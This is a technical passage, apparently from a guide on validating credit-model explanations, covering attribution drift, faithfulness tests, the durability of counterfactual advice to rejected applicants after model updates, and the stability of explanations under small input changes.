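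A single tree cannot fully describe an ensemble, so the method tries every tree in the ensemble and keeps the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. In a forest of 100 trees for predicting breast cancer, the predicted malignancy rate fell by 25.3 points between two sets of cases. The worst tree left 31.2% of the fall unexplained, and the best left 0.4%. A lender can use the unexplained share to recognize when not to trust a simple explanation of a change in its portfolio. However, a lender that investigated only when its approval rate changed would never run the method on the swap example, where the rate stayed the same.

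### Whether faithfulness falls in later periods

Attributions can stay stable while describing the model badly, so faithfulness needs its own test in each period. Ozechi tested attributions for an isolation forest, a fraud detector that divides transactions by random splits and treats those isolated in few splits as suspicious. A companion method called ExIFFI converts the splits into attributions. The test resets the five inputs with the largest attributions to their training-period medians and measures the relative change in the fraud score. A larger change counts as greater faithfulness.

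For a detector trained once and then held fixed, the average movement fell 9.1%, from 0.0349 in the first period to 0.0317 in the fourth. Rankings of the inputs changed only moderately, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.83 between neighbouring periods. Ozechi concludes that lenders and other users must monitor faithfulness separately, because they cannot tell from detection performance or stable rankings that it has fallen.

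The experiment does not support the part about detection performance. The fixed detector's F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of alerts that were correct, fell 24%, from 0.27 to 0.20. This was much larger than the decline in faithfulness, and anyone monitoring detection would have noticed it. The paper acknowledges that the two fell together. Faithfulness could fall without a noticeable drop in detection performance, but this dataset contains no example of that.

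Measured faithfulness can also fall when an explanation is as accurate as before. Suppose a score equals 10 plus a single input whose training median is 0. An explanation that names this input is perfectly faithful. But if the input's typical value falls from 2 to 1, resetting it to that median will move the score half as far, and measured faithfulness will fall. Some or all of the 9.1% could come from such a change in the transactions. Infidelity avoids the problem in this example because the predicted and actual movements both fall by half.

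Another safeguard is to compare each explanation with a random one from the same period. *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2022) tested text classifiers on material unlike their training data and found that faithfulness scores often rose. For a model trained on Yelp reviews and applied to sentences about films, the sufficiency of the best attribution method (in a version where higher is better) rose from 0.32 to 0.45. A validator who looked only at this score would have reported an improvement, but the score of randomly chosen words rose from 0.23 to 0.41, so the method's advantage over chance shrank from 0.09 to 0.04.

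Ozechi compared ExIFFI's five inputs with randomly chosen ones, and ExIFFI's moved the score many times as far. This is good evidence that the attributions are informative, but the 9.1% figure is not relative to the random baseline.

Other research gives no reason to expect faithfulness to fall whenever accuracy does. Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, tested eight attribution methods on six text datasets split by time. In the three datasets where the classifier became less accurate in later periods, sufficiency, a measure of faithfulness, fell in only five of the 24 combinations of method and dataset. Some methods beat random attributions in most settings, but LIME and a gradient version of SHAP did not. The study used language models, so its ranking of methods may not apply to credit data. Still, the results show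 that a single dataset and method cannot establish a general rate of decay in faithfulness.

### Repeating the test with a retrained model

The last step is to retrain the model on newer data and explain the same cases again. Ozechi retrained the fraud detector on all data up to each period, then reset the five inputs identified in the original model's explanations. This moved the updated detector's score 72% to 77% as far as resetting the five inputs from fresh explanations did, but still about 14 to 16 times as far as resetting random inputs.

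The gap was already 25% in the first period and was 28% in the fourth, so it hardly grew as the data moved further from the original training period. This suggests that most of the loss comes from explaining one model with another model's attributions rather than from drift. Retraining the detector on the original data with a new random seed would test this. If the old explanations again kept about 75% of the effect, drift would not be the cause. Ozechi does not report this control, but a lender can easily run it.

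For adverse action notices, the validator should first keep the reference data fixed and count how many of the applicants refused by both the old and new models get different principal reasons. The validator should compare this count with the seed-to-seed variation from the previous section, then refresh the reference data and count again. This shows how many notices change because of the model and how many because of the reference data.

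### Why two credit studies reached different results

John studied lending data for 2015 to 2024 and retrained an XGBoost model each year on all earlier years. The data appear simulated and include a recession in which unemployment rises from about 5% to over 15%. With a fixed reference set, SHAP rankings changed noticeably from year to year. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of inputs, ranged from 0.76 to 0.91.

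John tried three remedies: reweighting the attributions of inputs that had drifted, drawing the reference data from a sliding window of recent applicants, and smoothing the attributions with a simple regression model. The sliding window gave the most consistent improvement. The regression model was about as stable but took more computation, while reweighting helped in some years and hurt in others.

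Tiwari's result looks like the opposite. With one fixed XGBoost model, the SHAP rankings of 18 inputs for 2017 and 2018 had a Spearman correlation of 0.9959, even though utilisation had drifted well past the usual threshold and nobody had refreshed anything to keep the rankings steady.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. For 18 inputs, a Spearman correlation of 0.9959 means that two pairs of neighbouring inputs changed places. Kendall's tau for the same change is about 0.97, which is closer to John's figures but still higher. The results for overlap among the leading inputs are also closer than they first appear. Tiwari reports that nine of the top ten inputs (90%) overlapped. John's lowest overlap is 0.82, but it divides the number of shared inputs by the number of inputs on either list. By that measure, Tiwari's result is nine out of 11, which is also 0.82.

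The remaining difference probably has several causes:

- John's model changed every year, so its rankings include the variation that retraining produces even without a shift. Tiwari's model stayed fixed.
- John's data cover a recession, while Tiwari compares two adjacent years.
- In the Lending Club data, the largest drift affected utilisation, which was not among the model's five most important inputs.

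Neither study shows that individual applicants' reasons were stable, because both rank inputs by their average absolute attribution across many people. In the swap example, that average rises from 0.25 to 1 for both inputs. Their ranking would therefore appear perfectly stable, even though one input's average signed attribution rose to +1 and the other's fell to −1.

The swap also explains why refreshing the reference data would make attributions look more stable. Refreshing recentres the attributions on the current population, which removes much of the change that a shift produces. John did not measure whether the refreshed explanations were more faithful. The improvement in stability was also small, as the adaptive methods reached a tau of about 0.89, within the range that the fixed reference set had achieved in different years.

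### What to monitor

Once the model is in use, a lender can check some signals before sending any decisions and others only after outcomes are known, but no single signal reveals every failure.

| Signal | Needs outcomes | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of each input | No | A change in who applies | Raises alarms about inputs the model ignores |
| Distribution of predictions | No | A change in approval rates | Misses changes that cancel out |
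| Attributions against the training reference | No | A change in what drives the scores | Misses concept drift |
| Faithfulness compared with random attributions | No | Explanations that no longer fit the model | Misses errors in the model itself |
| Error rates by group | Yes | Concept drift and harm to one group | Arrives late and excludes refused applicants |

*Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021) describes a commercial cloud tool that ranks inputs by their attributions in training and in use, scores how well the rankings agree, and raises an alert when the score falls below 0.9. The score gives most weight to the inputs with the largest training attributions. If three inputs have training attributions of 5, 4 and 1 and the first two change places in use, the score is about 0.95 under the standard formula. A lender would get no alert, although the model's top input has changed. Lenders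 should therefore test a default threshold on their own data before relying on it.

Errors can also rise sharply while attributions stay stable. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, trained a random forest on the COMPAS data and altered the age and race inputs in the test set. Among people who did not reoffend, the share the model wrongly flagged rose from 38% to 70% in the protected group and from 10% to 36% in the privileged group. Average SHAP values did not reveal this rise, because age was not among the top five inputs before or after the change.

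The researchers created what they call covariate drift by altering the inputs and leaving the outcomes unchanged. That changes the relation between recorded inputs and outcomes, so under the definitions used here it is closer to concept drift or a data-entry fault. Attributions unsurprisingly missed it. The practical lesson still holds, since a lender could have the same fault and would need error rates for each group to see who was harmed.

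Alarms can also go off when performance has not dropped. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) warns against assuming that a shift in an important input will harm performance, because the model may be robust to it. For example, if a penalty stops growing after four missed payments, applicants can go from five missed payments to seven without any change in their scores.

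Combining monitors reduces the risk of missing a problem but increases the number of false alarms. The system that Zafar and colleagues propose flags a model for audit if the leading inputs or their order changes, a drift detector fires, or the model's estimated performance drops. It did so in all 22 of their experiments. But every experiment used shifted data, so the results do not show how often it would flag a model when nothing was wrong. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false positives and alert fatigue.

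The risk of a false alarm grows quickly with more monitors and more months. If four independent monitors each give a false alarm in 5% of months, at least one will do so in about 19% of months, and the chance of at least one false alarm during a year is about 91%. A lender can set better thresholds by running the whole system on pairs of random samples from the same period, where any alarm must be false. It can also reserve full audits for alarms that persist or that change a material share of notices.

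### When to regenerate explanations

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. After a model update, the lender should generate explanations for new decisions from the new model and replace any stored reason codes or explanation settings that depend on the old one. Ozechi also recommends using the new model for explanations where users need accurate descriptions of current decisions. Notices that the lender has already sent should keep their original reasons, because those describe the model that made the decision, although the advice they imply may no longer work.

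Covariate shift may make the reference data outdated, although it does not by itself require a lender to regenerate anything if the model is fixed. There is a good argument for refreshing the data, since an applicant refused today would probably want to know how she differs from people the lender approves today. A lender that does so should keep two reference sets, using the recent one for the reasons on notices and freezing the original so that monitoring can still detect a shift. It should refresh the recent set on a schedule set in advance and record how many notices change each time.

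If the cause is concept drift, the lender has to correct or replace the model before new explanations can help. If the cause is a data fault, such as a supplier reporting income in the wrong units, the lender should repair the records, rescore the affected applicants and correct any decisions and notices that relied on the error. The lender should not refresh the reference data in this case, because that would make the faulty values look normal and stop them from triggering the alarm.

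## Testing whether advice to rejected applicants survives a model update

Advice on how to qualify for credit can fail if the lender retrains its model before the applicant reapplies, because the new model will score her next application. Standard counterfactual searches don't account for this. They find the smallest change that would get her approved under the current model. When inputs are continuous, that change puts her exactly on the decision boundary, the line between refusal and approval, because if it put her further inside the approval region, a slightly smaller change would also be enough.

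Suppose a lender approves an application when

$$0.04 \times \text{income in thousands} - 3 \times \text{utilisation} \ge 1.$$

An applicant with an income of 50 and utilisation of 0.60 scores 0.2, so the lender refuses her. Utilisation of 0.333 would raise her score to 1, and the lender tells her to reach that figure. While she pays down her card, the lender retrains the model, and the penalty on utilisation rises from 3 to 3.3. When she reaches the target, her new score is 2 − 1.1 = 0.9, and the lender refuses her again. Utilisation of 0.30 would have given her a score of 1.01 and an approval. On a card with a $10,000 limit, reaching 0.30 instead of 0.333 takes about $333 of extra repayment.

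A small margin would have been enough here, but the lender did not know in advance which weight would move, or how far.

### How often retraining invalidates advice

In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) used real data to test whether advice survives a model update. They trained a model on one dataset, generated advice for the people it rejected, and trained a second model with the same settings on a shifted dataset. They then counted how often the second model would still reject people who had followed the advice. They compared Wachter and colleagues' method, which searches for the closest change that would reverse the decision, with the method from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018), which restricts the search to changes that people can make. One pair of datasets covered bail decisions from 1978 and 1980. Another was a German credit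 dataset before and after coding errors were corrected.

| Model | Bail, closest change | Bail, actionable change | Credit, closest change | Credit, actionable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 97% | 4% | 8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 3% | 0% | 100% |
| Random forest | 1% | 0% | 37% | 35% |
| XGBoost | 0% | 0% | 24% | 8% |

The failure rates follow no pattern that a lender could use to predict the rate for its own model. Advice from tree ensembles looked safe on the bail data, but up to 37% of it failed on the credit data. Accuracy did not predict failure either. On the bail data, the second logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the first (95.4% against 94%), yet nearly all of the first model's advice failed under the second.

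Rawal and colleagues attribute the failures to the shift in the data because they kept the training settings the same. But advice can fail without any shift. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, retrained neural networks on the same data with new random seeds. On a breast cancer dataset, only 50% of closest-change counterfactuals survived. Yet averaged over four datasets, a new seed changed fewer than 5% of predictions. Many counterfactuals can fail even when few predictions change, because retraining mostly changes predictions near the decision boundary, where closest-change counterfactuals all lie. A lender therefore cannot assume its advice is safe just because its old and new models agree on 95% of applicants.

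Rawal and colleagues also derived a formula for the failure rate. Suppose the model is linear and retraining moves its boundary a distance $\delta$ against applicants without tilting it. Advice then fails if it cleared the old boundary by less than $\delta$. They assume that the search has the same chance of stopping at every step, which gives these margins an exponential distribution with rate $\rho$. The share of advice that fails is

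$$1 - e^{-\rho\delta}.$$

The average margin is $1/\rho$. If the boundary moves that far, 63% of the advice fails, and if it moves half as far, 39% does. Rawal and colleagues argue that these failure rates are lower bounds for curved boundaries, but that holds only for shifts that go against applicants. When they moved the average inputs of a synthetic dataset in one direction, the advice survived, and the table above contains several zeros. The formula also does not cover a boundary that tilts, as it does in the worked example. It still shows that the advice's survival depends on the size of the margin relative to a typical update.

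### Guarding against the worst update

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed the first method designed for this problem, called ROAR. It chooses the advice $x''$ for an applicant $x$ by solving

$$x'' = \arg\min_{x'' \in \mathcal{A}} \; \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \ell\big(\mathcal{M}_{\delta}(x''), 1\big) + \lambda\, c(x, x'').$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ contains the changes an applicant can make, $\Delta$ contains the plausible changes to the model's weights, $\ell$ is a penalty for falling short of approval, and $c$ is the burden on the applicant. The algorithm finds the weight change that most weakens the current advice, adjusts the advice to withstand it, and repeats until the advice stops changing.

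In the worked example, the lender might expect the income weight to fall no lower than 0.038 and the utilisation weight to rise no higher than 3.3. If both reach these limits, the applicant needs utilisation of 27.3% to be approved. ROAR does not require approval in this worst case, because it weighs the penalty against the effort the change takes. If $\lambda$ is too high, it can recommend an easy change that fails.

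Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on the German credit data and on 2,102 loans to small businesses in California from 1989 to 2012. The table shows their results for logistic regression. Cost is the total change in the inputs, measured on a common scale.

| Method | German credit: cost | German credit: still valid | Business loans: cost | Business loans: still valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest change | 1.02 | 54% | 3.57 | 31% |
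| Actionable change | 0.85 | 53% | 1.50 | 16% |
| ROAR | 3.13 | 94% | 3.14 | 98% |

On the German data, ROAR required about three times as much change from applicants, which makes it hard to accept Upadhyay and colleagues' claim that this robustness does not require substantially more change. On the business loans, ROAR required twice as much change as the actionable method but slightly less than the closest-change search, so that search evidently did not find the closest change.

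ROAR works on linear models, so it first uses LIME to approximate a neural network with one. On the German data, 22% of its advice for the neural network failed on the original model, before any update. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse*, note that LIME's approximation may be inaccurate near the boundary. They also object that ROAR is too conservative because it assumes each recommendation will be followed by the update most damaging to it. Their alternative fits a linear approximation to the boundary, shifts it towards the approval region, and runs an ordinary search against the shifted line. This makes it easier to add practical constraints, such as changing only whole numbers of accounts.

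The search may also stop at a poor answer. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows that earlier robust methods return local optima, and gives an algorithm that finds the true optimum for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression.

### Guarantees over retrained models

Later methods test advice against a stated set of future models instead of the worst case. *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change* (Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango, 2024) introduced BetaRCE, which takes advice from any other method and adjusts it until enough retrained models would approve an applicant who followed it. The lender first defines the updates it expects, such as new random seeds or resampled training data, and trains a few dozen models with those changes. The share of these models that would approve the applicant estimates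 the chance that the advice will survive such an update, and a calculation using the beta distribution gives a lower bound on that chance.

With 32 models, as in Stępka and colleagues' experiments, unanimous approval gives a 95% lower bound of about 94% on the chance that the advice survives. A single rejection reduces the bound to about 88%, so a lender that wants at least a 90% chance of survival needs all 32 models to approve. The method works with any type of model, including the tree ensembles some lenders use. The guarantee covers only the updates the lender defined. When the researchers tested advice on other kinds of update, its survival rate sometimes dropped by up to four percentage points.

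For random forests, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes work by Forel and colleagues, who also treat validity as a probability over the randomness of retraining. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) introduces a generative model that produces advice with an average approval probability above a chosen level across an ensemble of models. The lender can raise that level without retraining anything. The average can be high even if some models would reject an applicant who followed the advice, so a validator should also count those models.

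Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, offer a guarantee with no probabilities in it. They consider all models whose training error is within $\epsilon$ of the best one, known as the Rashomon set, and approximate this set by an ellipsoid around the current weights $\hat\theta$. For a linear model with threshold $t$, advice $x_c$ is valid for every model in the ellipsoid if

$$\hat\theta^{\top}x_c - \sqrt{2\epsilon\, x_c^{\top}H^{-1}x_c} \;\ge\; t.$$

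The square root is the most points an applicant can lose under any of these models. The matrix $H$ measures how quickly the training error rises as the weights move, so weights that the data determine precisely add little to this number. An ellipsoid also prevents all the weights from taking their worst values at once. With the same ranges as before for the two weights, the applicant in the worked example would need utilisation of 28.9% instead of 27.3%.

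The guarantee covers only models that fit the current data almost equally well, so it may not cover a model trained on next year's data. For neural networks, Turbal and colleagues vary only the last layer, whereas full retraining changes every layer.

### What durable advice costs the applicant

Kostrzewa and Zięba compared these approaches under the same conditions. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network, covering eight kinds of change. One dataset was HELOC, a set of applications for home equity credit lines that FICO released. The table averages the HELOC results over all eight kinds of change. The third column includes everyone who asked for advice, so returning nothing, or advice that fails on the original model, lowers a method's score. The last column is the average change per input, in units of that input's typical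 spread.

| Method | How it chooses advice | Advice that worked and survived | Change required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest change | Stops at the boundary | 52% | 0.44 |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the most similar approved case | 83% | 0.86 |
| ROAR | Resists the worst change to a local linear model | 86% | 0.48 |
| APΔS | Resists random small changes to the network's weights | 94% | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Needs agreement among retrained models | 98% | 0.92 |
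| RNCE | Resists every small change to the weights | 99% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | Moves towards a stable approved case | 100% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher stability threshold | 100% | 1.37 |

Raising durability from 52% to 98% with BetaRCE roughly doubles the changes an applicant has to make. Beyond that point, extra effort gains little. The strict version of RobX requires 43% more change than the balanced one, with no measurable benefit. A lender that tuned its method only for durability could easily choose the strict version, since it is the applicant who has to make the extra changes.

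Rawal and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, advice that requires smaller changes from applicants is more likely to fail. The table shows that this trade-off applies only once a lender is searching efficiently. Advice from APΔS required less change than advice from the closest-change search and survived far more often. A validator should therefore check whether another method would give more durable advice for the same amount of change before accepting that durability requires too much change.

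APΔS would still be a risky choice on this evidence. On the breast cancer data, its advice survived 94% of small weight changes but only 11% of retrainings with a new seed. The method needs an estimate of how far the weights will move. That estimate was about six times as large for HELOC, which probably explains the better result on that dataset. When Kostrzewa and Zięba based the estimate on fully retrained networks, APΔS found no advice for any of the cases they tried. Two retrained networks can have very different weights and still make similar predictions, so a guarantee that covers small weight changes gives little assurance that advice will survive retraining.

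Published scores for the same method also conflict. ROAR's advice survived about 93% of the time on HELOC in this benchmark, counting only advice that worked initially, but about 59% of the time in tests by Stępka and colleagues. On a diabetes dataset, the figures were 93% and 42%. In the test that gave 42%, ROAR's recommended changes were more than ten times as large as those from an ordinary search, which suggests that the optimisation had gone wrong. A lender therefore cannot rely on a published survival rate. The benchmark also covers only neural networks and includes no inputs that applicants cannot change.

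### Testing with the lender's own updates

The most relevant evidence comes from the lender's own past model updates. For each past model, the validator can generate advice for the applicants that model rejected, then score the advised profiles with the model that replaced it. This shows how much of the advice would have failed. The test requires stored copies of old models, and it provides few observations because each update counts as only one, even if the validator tests 10,000 pieces of advice on it.

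To fill the gap, the validator can simulate updates by retraining the current model with new seeds, on resampled data, on the most recent data, and with any new design the lender plans to adopt. The validator reports the results for each kind of update separately, and must not test the advice on models that were used to generate or tune it. The report must also include the share of applicants who received advice, the share whose advice worked on the current model, and how much applicants had to change to follow it, since a method can improve any one of these figures by worsening the others.

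The test also has to allow for the time applicants take to act. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) shows that advice can fail even when the model never changes, because the applicant's other circumstances do. If the applicant in the worked example reaches utilisation of 0.333 after a year but her income has fallen from 50 to 48, the original model scores her 0.92 and rejects her. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed safety margin, some combination of trend and delay will make the advice fail. In their simulations, existing robust methods failed more often as trends grew stronger. They propose forecasting the applicant's likely circumstances when she reapplies and choosing a change that works across those forecasts. This depends on accurate forecasts, and few lenders could predict an individual's income well.

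Following the advice can change the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) defines advice as performatively valid if a model retrained on data that include the people who followed it would still accept them. Advice to cut utilisation could fail this test if many applicants followed it by moving their debt to places credit bureaus don't track, as in the earlier example of concept drift. The retrained model would then give less weight to low utilisation and could reject these applicants.

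### When applicants compete

A lender with a fixed budget may approve the best applicants up to a limit instead of everyone above a threshold. In *Setting the Right Expectations*, Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023) simulated this case and measured recourse reliability, the probability that someone who follows the advice is then accepted. Reliability was high under only a few of the conditions they tried. Applicants who improve their scores raise the score others need for approval, and new applicants raise it further.

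Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, trained a system to anticipate this competition by setting a higher target score, so that advice would hold for a chosen number of application rounds. Advice aimed at the most recent threshold was about 40% reliable. The trained system's advice could exceed 80%, but fewer applicants carried it out, and the longer the advice had to last, the fewer succeeded. These results come from a simulator with assumed rates of effort and discouragement, and the learning algorithm isn't guaranteed to find a good policy. They are a reason to test for the effects of competition where a lender rations credit, but they don't show that a lender could promise applicants that advice will stay valid for several rounds.

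### Whether a lender should honour its advice

Both Rawal and colleagues and Upadhyay and colleagues consider it critical, for reasons of fairness and credibility, that a lender can approve anyone who fully carries out its advice. The legal duties to explain do not require such approval, even if a counterfactual is a sufficient explanation, as the European court suggested it might be.

The argument for honouring advice after a model update is that the applicant spent money and effort following it, while the lender chose when to update. But the new model may be right to reject her. If the economy has worsened, an applicant who would have repaid last year may now default, which harms her as well as the lender.

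Honouring the advice may cost the lender little when updates are small. Suppose 1,000 refused applicants receive advice, 100 follow it and reapply within six months, and the new model would refuse 50 of those 100. The lender would then make 50 extra loans, mostly to people who narrowly miss the new threshold, as the applicant with 0.9 does. It could limit its risk further by putting an expiry date on the offer and requiring that the applicant's other inputs have not worsened. If she met those conditions, the lender would score her with both the old and new models and approve her if she passed either.

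A lender that promises to approve applicants who follow its advice, even after a model update, has a reason to choose advice that lasts. It also has a reason to ask for too much, since fewer applicants will then meet the conditions, so it still needs a check on how much its advice demands. A lender that makes no such promise should avoid implying one. "You would have been approved in March with utilisation of 33%" is still accurate after an update, while "reduce your utilisation to 33% to be approved" may not be.

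### Advice that favours some groups

A provider can make a counterfactual search favour some groups over others. The result depends on where the search starts, how it measures distance, which inputs it may change and when it stops, and the provider controls all of these. The provider could also train the model so that the search finds easy changes for one group but misses them for another, even if the decisions show no difference between the groups.

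A validator can look for differences between groups by comparing applicants whose scores fall short by the same amount. For each group, the validator should measure the share who receive any advice, the effort needed to follow it, and the share of advice that survives an update. Comparing effort alone can mislead. If one group is told to reach utilisation of 33% and another 25%, the first has the easier task but is more likely to be refused again.

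Advice that demands more effort from one group does not prove manipulation, because that group's inputs may be harder to change. To separate the two explanations, the validator runs an independent search on the same model, from many starting points and from slightly altered copies of each application, and records the valid change that requires the least effort. If the provider's advice requires 5% more effort than this minimum for one group and 60% more for another, the fault lies in the provider's search. If the minimum differs between groups, the cause is the model or the applicants' circumstances.

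Ceccon and colleagues promote equal treatment by keeping the target scores of rejected applicants similar. Two people with the same target can still need very different amounts of effort to reach it, so this would not catch the problem here. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* recommends periodic audits of whether a model offers people any recourse at all. Its example is defendants whom a model would otherwise predict to reoffend solely because of their age. Running that audit separately for each group would reveal people who are missing from the effort figures because the search found no action they could take.

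## Testing explanations against small changes to the input

An explanation can change even when the lender's model stays the same, because two records of the same applicant are rarely identical. A card issuer may report her balance a few days later, or she may round her income differently. These changes may hardly move her score, but a validator needs to know whether they change the reasons the lender gives her. US creditors must also give reasons for some refusals to raise an existing credit limit, as Shanklin and colleagues note, so a customer who asks in two successive months can receive two notices about almost the same file.

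### How the top reason can switch while the score stays the same

Suppose a lender's risk score is the higher of an applicant's utilisation rates on two credit cards, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and a higher score is worse. In March, one applicant uses 100% of her first limit and 99% of her second. In April, she uses 99% of the first and 100% of the second, so her score is 1.00 in both months.

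| Explanation | March: (1.00, 0.99) | April: (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients, zero reference | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values, zero reference | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

In March only the first card affects the score, so the gradient gives it all the weight. Integrated gradients also give it all the weight, because the first card's balance stays higher along the whole straight line from zero to her March figures. The Shapley calculation also includes cases where only one card has a balance. Adding the first card's balance raises the score by 1.00 if it comes first and by 0.01 if it comes second, which averages to 0.505.

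Her record moved about 0.014 between March and April. The gradient moved 100 times as far, while the Shapley values moved exactly as far as the record. Yet all three methods rank the first card as the top reason in March and the second card in April.

Both gradients are correct. In March, a small payment on the second card would leave her score unchanged. The gradients differ because the model has a sharp bend where the two cards' utilisations are equal, and her utilisations crossed that point.

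### From the first attacks to curvature

According to Baniecki and Biecek, Ghorbani and colleagues (2019) were the first to exploit this behaviour deliberately. Their attack on image classifiers repeatedly computes which small change to the image would most alter the explanation and applies it, while keeping every pixel within a small distance of its original value and the predicted class the same. Dombrowski and colleagues then showed that an attacker could choose the new explanation. In one case, they made it spell out "This explanation is manipulated" while the prediction stayed the same.

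Dombrowski and colleagues explained the weakness in terms of curvature, which is how quickly the gradient turns as the input moves. For a smooth model with a matrix of second derivatives $H$, called the Hessian, a small change $\delta$ in the input gives

$$\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H(x)\,\delta.$$

If the curvature is large, the gradient can change direction sharply even when $\delta$ points in a direction where the score is flat. The two-card model is an extreme case, with zero curvature on either side of the bend and infinite curvature at it. Many neural networks have thousands of such bends because their basic unit computes $\max(0, z)$.

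A decision tree's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and this account does not apply directly, but its SHAP values still inherit the jumps. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an example in which people of the same or nearly the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs, and concludes that SHAP values are stable only if the model is. It also proves that SHAP values that are stable across a neighbourhood are informative about the model in a formal sense, which isolated SHAP values may not be. Validators therefore have a reason to care about stability besides the inconvenience of changing notices.

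### Measurements on credit data

Several recent studies of credit data let the model's score change along with the explanation, so they cannot show how much the explanation changes while the score stays fixed. In *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, Baviskar (2025) attacked a small neural network that predicted credit default, moving each input by up to 0.05 standard deviations in the direction that most damaged the prediction. The model's AUC fell from 0.735 to 0.658, and the SHAP values became less similar to those from before the attack. Baviskar suggests that SHAP values change before accuracy drops and could give an early warning. However, the paper reports no figures for SHAP similarity, and an attack of only 0.01 standard deviations had already lowered the AUC to about 0.71.

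Validators should check whether a model's score is stable before testing its explanations. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), changing the inputs of a credit-risk ensemble by 1% moved the predicted probability of default by 0.078 on average and by as much as 0.33. When a model is this sensitive, unstable explanations may accurately reflect an unstable score.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, compared four tree-based models on the German credit data. They made 20 copies of each of 100 applicants with 3% random noise in the numerical inputs, and compared the SHAP values. Their stability score gives most weight to the inputs that ranked highest in the original explanation:

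$$\text{CIES} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\overline{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x) - \phi_j(x')|}}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right), \qquad w_j \propto \frac{1}{\text{rank}_j}.$$

The bar denotes an average over the copies $x'$, and a score of 1 means that nothing changed.

| Model | Accuracy | Stability score |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 77.0% | 0.973 |
| CatBoost | 79.5% | 0.969 |
| LightGBM | 76.5% | 0.930 |
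| XGBoost | 79.0% | 0.894 |

CatBoost was almost as stable as the random forest and more accurate, so high stability did not require lower accuracy here. The test set had only 200 applicants, so the difference in accuracy between CatBoost and XGBoost amounts to one applicant.

The way the training data was prepared also affected stability. Using a separate dataset about employees leaving a company, Văduva and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer outcome, a common remedy for unbalanced data. LightGBM's stability score fell from 0.936 to 0.700.

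The stated reasons can change even when the score is near 1. For the two-card applicant, the Shapley values in March and April give a score of 0.98, which is higher than any model achieved on the German data, yet her top reason changed.

### Ordinary and deliberate changes to medical images

Medical imaging offers more detailed evidence. A doctor may use a map of the pixels that influenced a model's diagnosis to decide where to take a biopsy, so a map that shifts when the image changes slightly can lead to physical harm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on eight neural networks, using photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

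The study's deliberate attack changed each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range, too little to see. It lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest without changing the predicted class. The study also applied three ordinary kinds of corruption: lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise. The table shows results for one network, ResNet50, on skin lesions. The last two columns give the structural similarity between the maps before and after the change, where 1 means identical. Grad-CAM++ highlights broad regions, and SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image.

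| Change to the image | Accuracy afterwards | Grad-CAM++ | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack | 91% | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Lower contrast | 90% | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Speckle noise | 73% | 0.78 | 0.61 |

The plain gradient scored only 0.29 under the attack. Lower contrast is the fairest test of ordinary corruption because accuracy hardly changed. In that test, Grad-CAM++'s similarity stayed high on ResNet50, but on another network, ConvNeXt, it was 0.58 even though accuracy stayed at 93%. Under JPEG compression and speckle noise the network made many more errors, so some changes in the maps were justified.

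Repetto and colleagues consider SmoothGrad the most robust method overall for convolutional networks. Oddly, its scores barely depend on whether the image was attacked, lost contrast or gained noise. SmoothGrad draws random noise each time it runs, so part of the difference between the original and altered images' explanations may come from the method itself. Running it twice on the same unaltered image would show how much.

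The choice of distance measure also affects which method ranks higher. For the DenseNet121 network under lower contrast, Grad-CAM++ had a higher structural similarity than SmoothGrad (0.95 against 0.60), but SmoothGrad had a smaller sum of squared pixel differences (8.6 against 11.9). Neither measure tests whether the explanations are faithful to the network.

### Choosing changes that a real applicant could produce

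The kind of limit used for pixel changes does not work well for a credit file. A shift of 0.05 standard deviations might mean a plausible $1,000 change in income but an impossible change of one twentieth of a missed payment. Each input needs its own limit, based on how much it varies between two honest records of the same person. Văduva and colleagues mention rounding of a few per cent in reported income and a credit inquiry that appears one entry late. The other rows in the table are illustrations.

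| Input | Ordinary variation | What must stay consistent |
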